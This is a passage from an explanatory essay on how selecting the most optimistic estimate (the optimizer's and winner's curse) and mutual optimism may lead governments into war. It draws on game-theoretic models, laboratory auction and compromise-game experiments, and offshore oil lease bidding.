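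Counting options can mislead, because many of them share errors. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how American planners since 1945 have looked to technology to offset their disadvantages, often with what seems unreasonable optimism. Suppose that all twenty plans in the example rely on the same new missile, and that half of the variance of their errors comes from misjudging it. The planner then attacks 55 per cent of the time instead of 85. If the plans share all of their error, she attacks 29 per cent of the time, and the plan she picks really is the best of the twenty, worth about 0.44. The same applies to draft settlements. If the only uncertainty about all five is whether the rival can be trusted, they behave like one uncertain settlement, and she again attacks 69 per cent of the time.

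But these figures assume that the planners overrate the missile as often as they underrate it. If they are habitually optimistic about new weapons, the shared error makes them more likely to attack. Adding 0.05 to every estimate in the original example raises the chance of a mistaken attack from 85 to 98 per cent with twenty plans, and from 9 to 19 per cent with one.

The status quo may also be less familiar than it looks, because a government that stays at peace must guess what its rival will do with the time, such as rearm or find allies. This uncertainty does not by itself favour fighting, since the planner may as easily underrate the danger as overrate it, but the way her analysts report it can. If she has five independent estimates of what waiting is worth, each unbiased around 0.50 with an error spread of 0.10, and she acts on the most alarming one, she will value waiting at about 0.38.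 A staff that brings her its best plan of attack and an intelligence service that brings her its worst warning would both be making selections that favour war.

Some errors favour fighting however many options there are. Kahneman and Renshon argue in *Hawkish Biases* that common psychological biases tend to do this. The effect of the tendency Friedman found, to judge false statements true, is less clear. He suggests that it may explain mutual optimism, inflated threats and overestimates of the chance that the status quo will change, all of which could encourage war. But a leader who too readily believes that an attack will succeed may believe just as readily that a treaty will hold.

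*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes a mistake in reasoning that inflates only the payoff from war. In its model, each of two countries knows its own resources but not its rival's, and the winner of a war takes everything both have, less the cost of fighting. Suppose a country has 100, its rival is equally likely to have 100 or nothing, and the cost is 5. The country wins half the time against a rich rival and 90 per cent of the time against a poor one. War is then worth 91.5 on average, less than the 100 it already has.

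A naive country knows that it wins 70 per cent of the time on average and that the winner gets 145 on average. It multiplies the two, concludes that war is worth 101.5, and prefers to fight. It has overlooked that the larger prize comes with the stronger opponent. The mistake does not affect the value it places on peace, which does not depend on the chance of winning. The paper proves that the mistake always makes war look better if richer rivals are both harder to beat and more rewarding to defeat. A government could easily make this mistake by asking its generals for the chance of victory and its economists for the value of the territory, then multiplying the two answers.

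## Models of two sides: what a rival's choice reveals

If each side knows things the other does not about who would win, a rival's choice to fight or hold back is evidence about the likely winner. Auctions are the simplest setting for seeing how such evidence works and how ignoring it does harm.

### Winning as bad news

Suppose an oil field for sale would be worth the same unknown amount to any buyer, which economists call a common value. Each of n bidders has an unbiased estimate, with an error equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and +a. The n errors divide that range, which is 2a wide, into n + 1 gaps of equal average width. The highest error is therefore on average one gap below the top of the range, at a × (n − 1)/(n + 1). With errors of up to $10 million and nine bidders, the highest estimate is on average $8 million too high.

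If every bidder offers what he thinks the field is worth, the winner loses $8 million on average. If he paid only the second-highest bid, he would still lose $6 million on average, because the second-highest of nine estimates is too high by that amount.

A rational bidder avoids the winner's curse by estimating the field's value on the assumption that he wins. Only that case matters to his bid, because he pays nothing if he loses. If everyone bids in the same way, he wins only when the other eight estimates are lower than his. If his estimate is $100 million, he should value the field at $92 million and bid less than that to leave himself a profit.

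How much less a bidder should bid depends on how the others bid. In an equilibrium, no bidder could do better by changing his bid while the rest keep theirs. If the winner pays his own bid, and the bidders had no idea of the field's value before they saw their estimates, each bidder subtracts the full $10 million from his estimate in equilibrium. The winner then pays on average $2 million less than the field is worth. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of bidders.

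| Number of bidders | Highest estimate is too high by | Equilibrium reduction in each bid | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.3 million | $10 million | $6.7 million |
| 4 | $6 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| 9 | $8 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| 19 | $9 million | $10 million | $1 million |

With more bidders, the winner is likely to have overestimated the prize by more, but competition also forces each bidder to accept a smaller profit. With errors of this kind the two effects cancel, so bidders lower their bids below their estimates by the same amount. In equilibrium, bidders expect no loss however many rivals they have, but real bidders, in laboratories and in oil auctions, have not always lowered their bids enough.

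The optimizer's curse can occur without a rival. If one planner estimates the value of nine plans that are each worth 100, with errors of up to 10 either way, her highest estimate also averages 108. But she sees all nine estimates, so to correct the highest she needs to know only how noisy the estimates are and how much such plans usually differ. The winning bidder sees only his own estimate and has to infer the other eight from the fact that he won, so his correction depends on what his rivals know and how they bid.

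A winner can also lose money when the prize has no common value. Suppose nine companies want the same site for different purposes, and each misjudges what the site is worth to itself. The winner will tend to be a company that overrated its own project. But the other companies' estimates have no bearing on that project, so the winner learns nothing new about it by winning, and could have corrected its estimate before the auction by the planner's method.

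War resembles both private-value and common-value auctions. A government's losses from fighting are mostly a private value, like the value of a site to one company. The chance of victory is closer to a common value, because whatever raises one side's chance lowers the other's by the same amount. A rival's private information about its army is therefore also relevant to one's own chance of winning.

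### When both sides must agree to fight

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that optimism on both sides will not lead two rational governments to fight if a war needs the consent of both.

They illustrate it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small cost, say 0.1, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Neither wins anything in a tie. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

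Alice rolls a 4. She would beat three of Bob's six possible numbers and lose to two, so she expects to gain 1/6, which is more than the cost of playing. By the same reasoning, a 5 or a 6 is worth playing and a 3 is not, and Bob will judge his own rolls the same way. But if Bob agrees only when he has at least a 4, Alice's 4 can at best tie. Her 5 would be equally likely to win, tie or lose, so after the cost she would lose on average. Only a 6 is still worth playing. Bob can work this out too, so he also agrees only with a 6. Every game is then a tie that both of them pay to play, so neither should ever agree to play.

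The theorem is far more general, allowing the two governments to have any private information about who would win, what war would cost and what a settlement would bring. There is no equilibrium with war if they start from the same beliefs, if either can choose the settlement instead, and if both know when a war is about to happen.

The proof relies on averages. Suppose that a settlement gives each side half the prize and that war costs each side a tenth of the prize's value. Each side will then agree to fight only if it thinks it has at least a 60 per cent chance of winning. If each side's beliefs are right on average across all the situations in which both would fight, each must win at least 60 per cent of the wars, which is impossible.

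The theorem does not rule out wars caused by the optimizer's curse. It does not apply to the planner in the earlier examples because she takes her highest estimate at face value, so her beliefs are not right on average in the wars she chooses. Rational governments would have lowered their estimates before considering each other's choices.

A planner could still take warning from a rival's behaviour. In the example where both staffs search through twenty plans, the two governments together expect about 1.12 from a war that can yield only 0.70. If each saw that the other was also eager to fight, it could tell that at least one estimate was badly wrong, even without knowing about the optimizer's curse. But each may decide that the other side made the mistake.

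Fey and Ramsay find that their result still holds if leaders are not fully rational and ignore some unwelcome information, for example if a ruler would recognise a coming victory but never a coming defeat. It can fail if the two governments start with different beliefs that no private information explains, as people do in Van den Steen's model. Each government would then take its rival's willingness to fight as further evidence that the rival was deluded.

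Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that the theorem predicts peace because the rules of the game let one side impose a settlement on the other. Suppose both governments know that each has an even chance of winning and that war would cost each of them 0.25, so fighting is worth 0.25 to both. The settlement on offer gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules the first can choose the settlement and the second has to accept it. Neither government is uncertain about anything in this example, and they stay at peace only because the second can't start a war.

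Fey and Ramsay chose this rule so that war would happen only if both sides preferred it, and any war could be attributed to mutual optimism alone. This is a fair way to test an argument, but it limits what the result implies about real crises, where a country invaded by its neighbour is at war whether it consents or not.

Slantchev and Tarar also doubt that a rival's willingness to fight reveals as much as a trader's willingness to trade. Someone offered a bet can always decline it, and only people who expect to win have a reason to accept, so accepting is a reliable sign of confidence. A government that threatens war may be bluffing, so its threat reveals little unless making it carries a real risk of war.

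### When either side can attack

If either side can start a war alone, a government's choice matters only when its rival holds back, because there will be a war anyway if the rival attacks. A rational government should therefore ask how well it would do in a war against the kind of rival that holds back.

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, work through an example with a new weapon such as poison gas. Each country is equally likely to have gas it can attack with, only gas masks, or neither, and it knows only its own equipment. The status quo gives each side 0.5. The cost of war can be anything below 1/15, and the table uses 0.05.

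| A country with | Chance of beating a rival with gas | With masks | With neither | Average payoff from war against all rivals | Average payoff from war against rivals that hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.517 | 0.55 |
| Masks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.317 | 0.45 |

In the only equilibrium, a country attacks if and only if it has gas. A country that looked only at its average payoff against all rivals would prefer war to its 0.5 whenever it had either gas or masks.

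The last column shows why. The rivals that hold back are those with masks and those with neither. Against them, a country with gas expects 0.55 from attacking and 0.5 from peace, so it should attack. A country with masks expects only 0.45 from attacking, so it should wait. It was optimistic because of its 70 per cent chance of beating a rival with gas, but that rival will attack anyway, so the country gets the benefit of its masks without starting a war. By waiting it earns 0.65 against rivals with gas and 0.5 against the others, an average of 0.55. By attacking everyone it would earn 0.517.

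The nine possible pairings are equally likely, and war breaks out in the five where at least one country has gas. In two of those wars, one country has neither gas nor masks and expects to do badly. When both countries have masks, both expect to do better in a war than under the status quo, but they stay at peace. So in this example mutual optimism is neither necessary for war nor enough to cause it.

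More information does not always prevent war. Suppose two countries with masks face each other, and spies tell the first exactly what the second has. The second knows this. A well-informed country never attacks a rival with masks, because its chance of winning would be at most one half. The second country can therefore no longer expect rivals with gas to attack it. Its choice now matters against every kind of rival, its average payoff from attacking is 0.517, and it attacks. Fey and Ramsay find that, in general, war results if both sides are optimistic and one of them learns the whole truth. The informed side attacks only when it would gain, so its restraint makes the uninformed side more confident.

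In their other example, no country is optimistic. Two of the three kinds of country are sound, and the third has a weakness that the others can exploit. Sound countries have an even chance against each other and a 65 per cent chance against a weak one. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, a sound country expects 0.45 from fighting a random rival, less than the 0.5 it already has, and a weak country expects only 0.3, so nobody attacks if everyone expects peace.

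But there is a second equilibrium, in which every sound country attacks. If sound rivals are going to attack anyway, a sound country's choice matters only when its rival is weak. Against a weak rival it expects 0.55, so attacking is the better choice, and war breaks out in eight cases out of nine. Sound and weak countries alike would have been better off at peace, so two governments that could talk to each other might well settle on the peaceful equilibrium. The example therefore shows that pessimists can rationally fight, but it doesn't show that they often do.

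The two examples illustrate more general results. If either side can start a war, and at least one side might in some situation expect to do better by fighting than by settling, every equilibrium in which governments don't randomise carries some risk of war. If neither side could ever expect this, a peaceful equilibrium exists. Whenever an equilibrium includes wars, some of them happen without mutual optimism.

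In an earlier version of the argument, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) compare war to a light in an office that two graduate students share. Either student can switch it on, so when both are in and the light is on, it would be a mistake to say it is on because both are there.

This means that one overoptimistic staff is enough to cause a mistaken attack, so each side adds to the risk. The earlier planner with a single plan wrongly preferred to attack 9 per cent of the time. If each government has one such plan and their errors are independent, at least one of them wrongly prefers to attack 17 per cent of the time.

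### The dispute about mutual optimism

Slantchev and Tarar think that mutual optimism does cause war in the model most theorists use, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. A state satisfied with the status quo faces a dissatisfied challenger. The satisfied state knows its own strength but is unsure of the challenger's.

Suppose a strong challenger would win a war 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 40 per cent, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A strong challenger then accepts any share of at least 0.7, and a weak one any share of at least 0.3. If the contented state offers 0.7, both kinds accept, so it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.3, a weak challenger accepts and the contented state keeps 0.7, but a strong one fights, which leaves the contented state with 0.1 on average. If q is the probability that the challenger is strong, the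 low offer is worth 0.7 − 0.6 × q on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever q is below two thirds.

Slantchev and Tarar call the contented state optimistic when q is below this threshold and the challenger optimistic when it is strong. Under these definitions, war breaks out exactly when both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay reply that this is close to being true by definition, because the threshold for optimism is the point below which the state makes the risky offer. They prefer to define mutual optimism as an empty bargaining range. If q is 0.6, for example, the contented state expects 0.26 from war and a strong challenger expects 0.70. These add up to 0.96, so both would prefer a settlement that gave the challenger 0.72. Yet the contented state offers 0.3, and war follows 60 per cent of the time. By Fey and Ramsay's definition, there is mutual optimism only if q is below 0.5. Between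 0.5 and two thirds, war happens because the contented state gambles on a low offer even though it knows the challenger is probably strong.

They also ask how a challenger that knows its true chances can be called optimistic, and they show that Slantchev and Tarar's result fails if the challenger is even slightly unsure of the other side's strength. In that case, a weak challenger must sometimes fight too. The result still seems nearly right when this uncertainty is small, since they also find that such wars become vanishingly rare as it shrinks.

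The two pairs of scholars also disagree about the moment just before the war. Once the challenger has refused 0.3, the contented state knows it faces a strong enemy. It would now like to offer 0.7 and avoid the war, but the model's rules allow only one offer. Fey and Ramsay therefore think the rules cause the war. In their view, if both sides knew they were about to fight and could telephone each other, at least one would propose a deal that the other would accept.

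Slantchev and Tarar answer that a refusal need not end optimism. Suppose the challenger's chance of winning is 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and the contented state thinks these are 37, 33 and 30 per cent likely. With the same costs, its best offer is 0.15, which only the weakest challenger accepts. After a refusal, it still thinks the middle strength is slightly more likely than the highest. If it could make one more offer, it would propose 0.40 and still risk a war with the strongest.

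They add that unlimited telephone calls would produce an absurd result, because a contented state could put off war forever by reopening the talks. It would never concede anything, and the challenger could never use force to get better terms. Threats work only if there is a final moment after which refusal means war. Real crises do have deadlines, but a last offer made before the deadline could still prevent some of these wars.

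In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), Fey and Ramsay try several other definitions of mutual optimism in models with bargaining. Mutual optimism is not both necessary and sufficient for war under any of them. This doesn't rule it out as a cause of war, because few causes are both necessary and sufficient. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, though some smokers never get the disease and some people who never smoked do.

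Both sides of the dispute accept that a state which underrates its rival runs a higher risk of war, and selecting among estimates can lead a state to do so. Suppose the true probability that the challenger is strong is 0.75, so the contented state should offer 0.7. Five analysts estimate this probability independently, without bias and with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the leader believes the most reassuring of the five, she will on average put the probability at about 0.63, which is below the threshold. At that estimate she makes the low offer and expects about 0.32 from it. Its true expected value is 0.25, less than the 0.30 she could have kept for certain, and it leads to war three times in four. A leader who believed the most alarming analyst would avoid the war, but she might make large concessions to a weak challenger.

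### Many parties that could each act alone

The risk grows further when several parties could each start a war. Suppose each of five governments has an independent 9 per cent chance of wrongly judging that an attack is worthwhile. The chance that none makes this mistake is 0.91⁵, or 62 per cent, so at least one attacks wrongly 38 per cent of the time. This matches the earlier figure for one planner with five plans, because in both cases the most optimistic estimate determines whether there is an attack.

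Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, describe a general form of this problem. Several agents who care only about the common good can each undertake an initiative that would affect them all. If each acts on its own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, even if no agent is careless, because the most enthusiastic one decides for everyone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the same comparison with auctions. The winner of an auction has paid more than any other participant thought the item was worth, and those participants may include everyone in the world interested in it. Likewise, someone who acts alone has often judged the action more favourably than everyone else who could have taken it.

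The model fits allies better than enemies. Five allied governments that want the same outcome and can each strike a common enemy come close to meeting its assumptions. Rivals in a crisis do not, because an attack that is bad for the group may be good for the attacker. The model's arithmetic still applies to rivals, but its conclusion about the common good does not.

An ally's restraint is also different evidence from a rival's. Suppose an attack is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea, and each ally judges correctly 91 per cent of the time. A government that favours the attack can be 91 per cent sure that it is right. If one ally has separately decided against it, the government should be only 50 per cent sure. If all four others have separately decided against it, the chance that the attack is a good idea is about one in a thousand. In the poison gas example, by contrast, a rival's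 restraint encouraged a country with gas to attack, because it meant the rival had none. If others have held back, a government should ask whether they were weak or thought the attack was a bad idea.

Governments that share a goal can reduce the problem by deciding together. If the five allies vote and attack only when a majority favours it, they attack wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity would nearly eliminate mistaken attacks, but a single mistaken ally could then block a worthwhile attack, which would happen 38 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the allies judge independently. If all five rely on the same intelligence and make the same mistakes, they will attack wrongly 9 per cent of the time under any voting rule.

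*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues for a rule of deferring to the group. An online critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that the historical record does not support such a rule. One possible reason is that people who act alone are sometimes right when the majority is wrong, for example because they know something the others do not. The case for deferring seems stronger for an attack than for most initiatives, since a government can usually attack later if it waits, but it cannot undo an attack.

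## Laboratory experiments with people

The theory of auctions assumes that bidders consider what they could learn from winning, and the theory of mutual optimism assumes that governments consider why a rival is willing to fight or to hold back. Since the early 1980s, researchers have put volunteers in similar situations with real money at stake. Most volunteers do not consider these things, at least at first. As a result, they pay too much in auctions, but they fought too little in the experiment that most resembles a decision about war.

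### Jars of coins

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) ran the first experiment to demonstrate the winner's curse, reported in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*. They held sealed-bid auctions with 419 MBA students in twelve economics classes at Boston University. Each student bid on 800 pennies, 160 nickels and two lots of paper clips. The experimenters assigned a value to each paper clip, so that every lot was worth $8, but the students did not know this total. The highest bidder paid the bid and received $8. Students also estimated each lot's value, and the closest estimate won $2.

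The students' average estimate was $5.13, more than a third below what the lots were worth, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. If the lots had been worth only the average estimate, the average loss would have been $4.88. A government that acted on its most optimistic analyst's estimate could make the same mistake even if most of its analysts were pessimistic.

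The result is less solid than it looks from the averages. Bazerman and Samuelson told students that they were competing in groups of 4 to 26, but did not form the groups. For each group size, they averaged the highest bids from every group the class could have formed. A handful of grossly inflated bids had a large effect on these averages. The students also received no feedback until the end.

The students barely lowered their bids when they were less sure of the value. When a student's range of plausible values was a dollar wider, the bid fell by only three cents. This was a clear mistake, because in the oil-field example the right reduction grows in proportion to the size of the errors. The students also ignored the number of rivals, but that is harder to fault, since the equilibrium reduction in that example doesn't depend on it.

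### What experience teaches

We may not learn much about experienced decision makers from students who have never bid before and get no feedback. In *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin (2001) review a long series of their own experiments that address this objection. Their auctions work like the oil-field example, with a computer choosing the item's value and the bidders' estimates. Kagel and Levin worked out for each bidder the lowest value the item could have, given his estimate. Anyone who bid that amount could not lose money, and in equilibrium everyone bids close to it. After each auction the bidders saw all the bids and estimates, the true value and the winner's profit. Each bidder started with some cash and had to stop bidding if he lost it all.

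Newcomers did badly even after two or three practice rounds. In their first nine auctions, the winner lost $2.57 on average, while equilibrium bids would have earned him $1.90. Only 17 per cent of these auctions were profitable for the winner, and 40 per cent of the participants went bankrupt. Of all bids, 59 per cent were higher than the item's average value when the bidder's estimate is the highest, so a few reckless people cannot explain the losses.

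*The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) reports auctions among people who had taken part in at least one earlier experiment. In auctions with three or four bidders, they made an average profit of $4.32, compared with the $7.48 that equilibrium bidding would have earned. In auctions with six or seven bidders, the same people lost $0.54 on average instead of earning $4.82. With more rivals, a bidder has to bid further below his estimate to break even, but these bidders bid more. They seem to have learned roughly how much to lower their bids in small auctions without learning why.

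The experimenters sometimes announced the lowest of the bidders' estimates. In theory this should raise the price, because rational bidders have already assumed that their own estimate is the highest, so most of them find the announcement encouraging. In small auctions the price did rise, by 38 per cent of the predicted amount. In large auctions it fell by $1.79 instead of rising by the predicted $1.78, probably because the highest bidders had overestimated the item's value and the announcement brought their estimates closer to the truth. An outside estimate may therefore help most when several over-optimistic parties are competing.

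Average results improve with experience partly because the worst bidders go bankrupt and drop out. Kagel and Levin (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found positive average profits only after bidders had gained experience and the worst overbidders had gone bankrupt, and even then profits were far below the equilibrium level. In a roughly similar way, leaders who lose wars may lose office, but their successors will not necessarily have learned from the defeat.

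Professional experience did not help much either. In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (1989), commercial construction executives competed to offer the lowest price for a job of unknown cost, and they suffered from the winner's curse in much the same way as the students. But Kagel and Levin found that bidders with extensive laboratory practice escaped it. Harrison and List reported in 2005 that experienced traders mostly avoided the curse in their usual role but often suffered from it in an unfamiliar one. If skill is this closely tied to a particular situation, an officer's long peacetime career may not prepare him to judge a plan for a war unlike any he has seen.

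Hansen and Lott argued in 1991 that Kagel and Levin's bidders were gambling sensibly. A participant cannot lose more than his starting cash, so someone with little to lose may do well to bid high. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all their bidders had enough cash to make such gambles unprofitable. The gamble also becomes less attractive with more rivals, yet their bidders bid more. Lind and Plott, in *The Winner's Curse*, repeated the experiment with participants who earned steady money in other auctions at the same time and agreed to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands. They too found the curse. But a leader who expects to lose office unless he wins a war may well have little to lose, so Hansen and Lott's argument may fit some wars better than it fits these auctions.

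### The curse without a rival

The takeover game, which Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985, has no competing bidders, so a buyer's overpaying cannot be explained by misjudging rivals or enjoying beating them. A company's value to its owner is a whole number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely, and only the owner knows it. The company is worth 50 per cent more to the buyer. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least as high as the company's value to the owner.

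Most buyers offer between 50 and 75. They typically reason that the company is worth 50 on average to its owner, and therefore 75 to them, so an offer of about 65 benefits both sides. But the owner accepts 65 only if the company is worth 65 or less to the owner. Companies bought at that price are worth 32.5 on average to their owners and about 49 to the buyer, who loses about 16 on average. Any offer below 100 loses a quarter of its amount on average when the owner accepts it, so the best offer is zero.

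Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the owner as well. Their participants, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chose a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards on a screen, numbered from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card's number, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. Otherwise nothing happened. The best bid is again zero, but the average bid ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. The share of bids that were zero ranged from under 10 per cent in some groups to 40 per cent in the best group.

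They then made the task much easier by using only two kinds of card, half worth 0 and half worth 99. A bid between those numbers makes no sense, because it can win only the worthless cards, and most participants saw this. Their real choice was between bidding zero and bidding 99, which gains 49.5 or loses 99 with equal chances. Only 30 to 59 per cent of bids were zero, again depending on the group.

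To test whether the participants simply liked to gamble, Charness and Levin offered 86 other people the same choice as a list of lotteries with the possible gains and losses written out. About 80 per cent took the lottery equivalent to bidding zero. Most people therefore turned down the gamble when they could see the possible gains and losses, but people often accepted it when they had to work these out from the rules. That required them to imagine that their bid had succeeded and ask which cards it could have won. Detailed instructions with more examples helped, but many bids were still too high.

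A planner choosing among several plans of attack faces a similar problem, also without a rival bidder. She would have to imagine that a plan has ranked first and ask what kind of error could have put it there. None of these experiments tested that task, since the participants knew exactly how the cards were distributed and had no noisy estimates to compare. But people who struggle with two kinds of card seem unlikely to correct easily for having picked the best-looking of twenty plans.

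Practice made little difference over the 60 rounds of a session. Charness and Levin also ran a version with cards numbered 20 to 119, in which the best bid is 40. After a round in which they won nothing, 46 per cent of these participants raised their bid and 19 per cent lowered it. After a loss, 52 per cent lowered it and 17 per cent raised it. The two reactions roughly cancelled out, so bids stayed too high.

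### Fighting less than theory predicts

Carrillo and Palfrey (2008), in *The Compromise Game*, came closest to testing a decision about war. Two players each draw a strength between 0 and 100, see only their own, and choose to fight or retreat. If either fights, the stronger player gets 1 and the weaker gets 0. If both retreat, each gets a fixed compromise payoff, 0.50 in some sessions and 0.39 in others. Fifty-six Princeton students each played 40 rounds with changing opponents.

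In theory everyone should fight, however weak. Suppose the compromise gives each player 0.50 and every rival with a strength below 50 retreats. As in the poison gas example, a player's choice matters only when the rival retreats. A player with a strength of 30 would beat such rivals 60 per cent of the time, so he should fight, as should anyone with a strength above 25. But if rivals reason the same way and retreat only below 25, he should fight above 12.5, and so on down to zero. This result holds whenever the winner of a fight does better than under the compromise and the loser does worse. Even if fighting reduced each side's payoff by 0.1, the theory would still predict a fight every time.

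The students chose to fight only about 60 per cent of the time. In some sessions both players retreated in nearly a quarter of the games. Nearly every student followed a cutoff, fighting when their strength was above some number and retreating when it was below. Carrillo and Palfrey estimated these cutoffs and compared them with the cutoff that would have earned the most against how the others actually played.

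| Player's position | Compromise payoff | Decisions to fight | Median cutoff | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.50 | 57% | 45.5 | 26 |
| Both choose at once | 0.39 | 66% | 37.5 | 17 |
| Chooses first | 0.50 | 54% | 42 | 18 |
| Chooses first | 0.39 | 59% | 42.5 | 15 |
| Chooses after the rival retreats | 0.50 | 57% | 38 | 26 |
| Chooses after the rival retreats | 0.39 | 64% | 36 | 18 |

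About 73 per cent of the cutoffs were at least 5 points too high, and 7 per cent were at least 5 points too low. Students of middling strength underrated their chances because they pictured an average opponent, but the opponents against whom their choice mattered were weaker than average. Private information about strength therefore led to more peace than the theory predicts.

Some of the students had already seen the rival retreat when they chose. They fought slightly more than the others, but their cutoffs were still much too high. If people only had trouble imagining a future event, these students should have come close to the best cutoff, so people also seem to infer too little from a retreat they have already seen. Experience did not clearly help, even though students learned their opponent's strength after every round. A taste for fairness does not explain the results either, since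 with a payoff of 0.39, two players who both retreated gave up more than a fifth of what they could have earned together.

Carrillo and Palfrey chose payoffs that suit some kinds of competition better than war. Fighting destroyed nothing in their game, and when the compromise paid 0.39, fighting increased the players' total earnings. Because the students fought less when the compromise paid more, people might retreat even more often if fighting were destructive. But the stakes were only 57 cents for the winner and 3 cents for the loser, and no student had to worry about what a rival might do with several more years of peace.

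### Cursed equilibrium

Overpaying in auctions and fighting too little in the compromise game can come from the same error. In 2005 the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a model of this error called cursed equilibrium. Each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number between 0 and 1 measures the error. At 0 the player is fully rational, and at 1 he treats other people's actions as if they revealed nothing. In between, his valuation is a weighted average of the valuations at those two extremes.

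The oil-field bidder whose estimate is $100 million should value the field at $92 million if he wins against eight rivals. A fully cursed bidder values it at $100 million, and a half-cursed one at $96 million. Lind and Plott noticed that bidders lose money even though their bids are closer to the equilibrium than to those of someone who makes no correction. Partial cursedness may explain this, because a large correction can still be too small to prevent a loss.

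In the takeover game, a fully cursed buyer knows that the owner accepts an offer B with probability B/100, but thinks the company is worth 75 to him whatever he offers. He therefore expects a payoff of (75 − B) × B/100, which is highest at an offer of 37.5. This is within the range of average bids in Charness and Levin's experiment, but below what most buyers offer when there is a real owner.

In the compromise game, a fully cursed player judges his chances against an average rival, so he fights only if his strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher than the compromise payoff M. For a degree of cursedness α, the cutoff is

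1 − (1 − M)/α

as long as α is greater than 1 − M. Otherwise everyone fights, as in the standard theory. With a compromise payoff of 0.50, the median cutoffs in the experiment match a value of α between about 0.8 and 0.9, which would mean that the students ignored most of what a retreat revealed.

The cursedness model does not fit all the results. With a payoff of 0.39 it allows no cutoff above 39, but the median among students who chose first was 42.5. Carrillo and Palfrey got their best fit by combining cursedness with random mistakes. The model also fails in Charness and Levin's game with two kinds of card, where even a fully cursed player would bid zero. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to that game at all, since the player has no opponent whose actions he could misread. Charness and Levin conclude that people make a more general mistake about what future events would reveal, and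 that misreading others is one form of it. Koch and Penczynski find that mistaken beliefs about rivals and the failure to reason about what winning reveals both matter in common-value auctions, so a good model of bidders would have to allow for both.

Whether cursedness favours war depends on what the rival's action reveals. In the compromise game, a rival who holds back is probably weak, and a player who misses this fights too little. In the poison gas example, a rival's restraint is bad news for a country with masks, and a fully cursed government would miss this and attack. If every government were fully cursed, war would break out in eight of the nine possible pairings instead of five. In the dice game, two fully cursed players would each agree to play with a 4 or higher, so they would play a quarter of the time instead of never.

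### When people do correct

Some experiments have found that people are better at accounting for selection. In *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021), pairs of participants played games in which only one of them had private information. The informed player's choices made the outcome worse for the other player in some games (adverse selection) and better in others (advantageous selection). Participants behaved very differently than in games where neither player had private information, which suggests that they took selection into account. More of them did so when the experimenters removed the uncertainty about how the other player would behave.

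This conflicts less with the auction results than it seems to, because people can allow for selection but not enough, as Kagel and Levin's experienced bidders did in large auctions. Newcomers also suffered clearly less from the curse in auctions where the price rose until only one bidder was left, so that everyone could watch rivals drop out.

Ali and colleagues also found that participants responded more to adverse than to advantageous selection, and they connect the difference to learning from payoffs. The compromise game fits this pattern, since a rival's retreat is good news and the students gave it too little weight. One possible reason is that people notice the loss when they ignore bad news but never see the gain they miss when they ignore good news. Experience would then correct unwise attacks more readily than unwise restraint. However, Kagel and Levin's bidders got their results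 within minutes and could try again at once, while a government may wait decades between wars and will probably face a different enemy in the next one.

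## Records of real decisions: oil leases, public projects and wars

Oil companies that bid for offshore leases have far more at stake than volunteers in a laboratory, and they make the same kind of decision hundreds of times. They also leave unusually good records, because when a company loses an auction, a rival usually drills the tract, and the production figures show what the losing bid would have bought. Agencies that build roads and railways leave a less complete record, because nobody learns what a rejected project would have cost. Governments that consider war leave the least, since they seldom write down a probability and keep their most important judgements secret.

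### Leases in the Gulf of Mexico

A 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three employees of the oil company Arco, drew attention to the winner's curse. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won everything it bid on at one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted to avoid a repeat. A company whose estimates are no higher than its rivals' should lose often, so winning everything suggested that Arco's estimates were higher. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes the three men's hypothesis that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued.

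Their evidence was that the industry had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico than it intended. Many economists doubted that large companies would repeat such a mistake year after year. In a 2003 survey of auction experiments, Kagel mentions a simpler explanation. An oil company gains if its rivals bid less, so complaining publicly about overbidding could be a way to bring prices down. The companies' bids and earnings are better evidence than their public statements.

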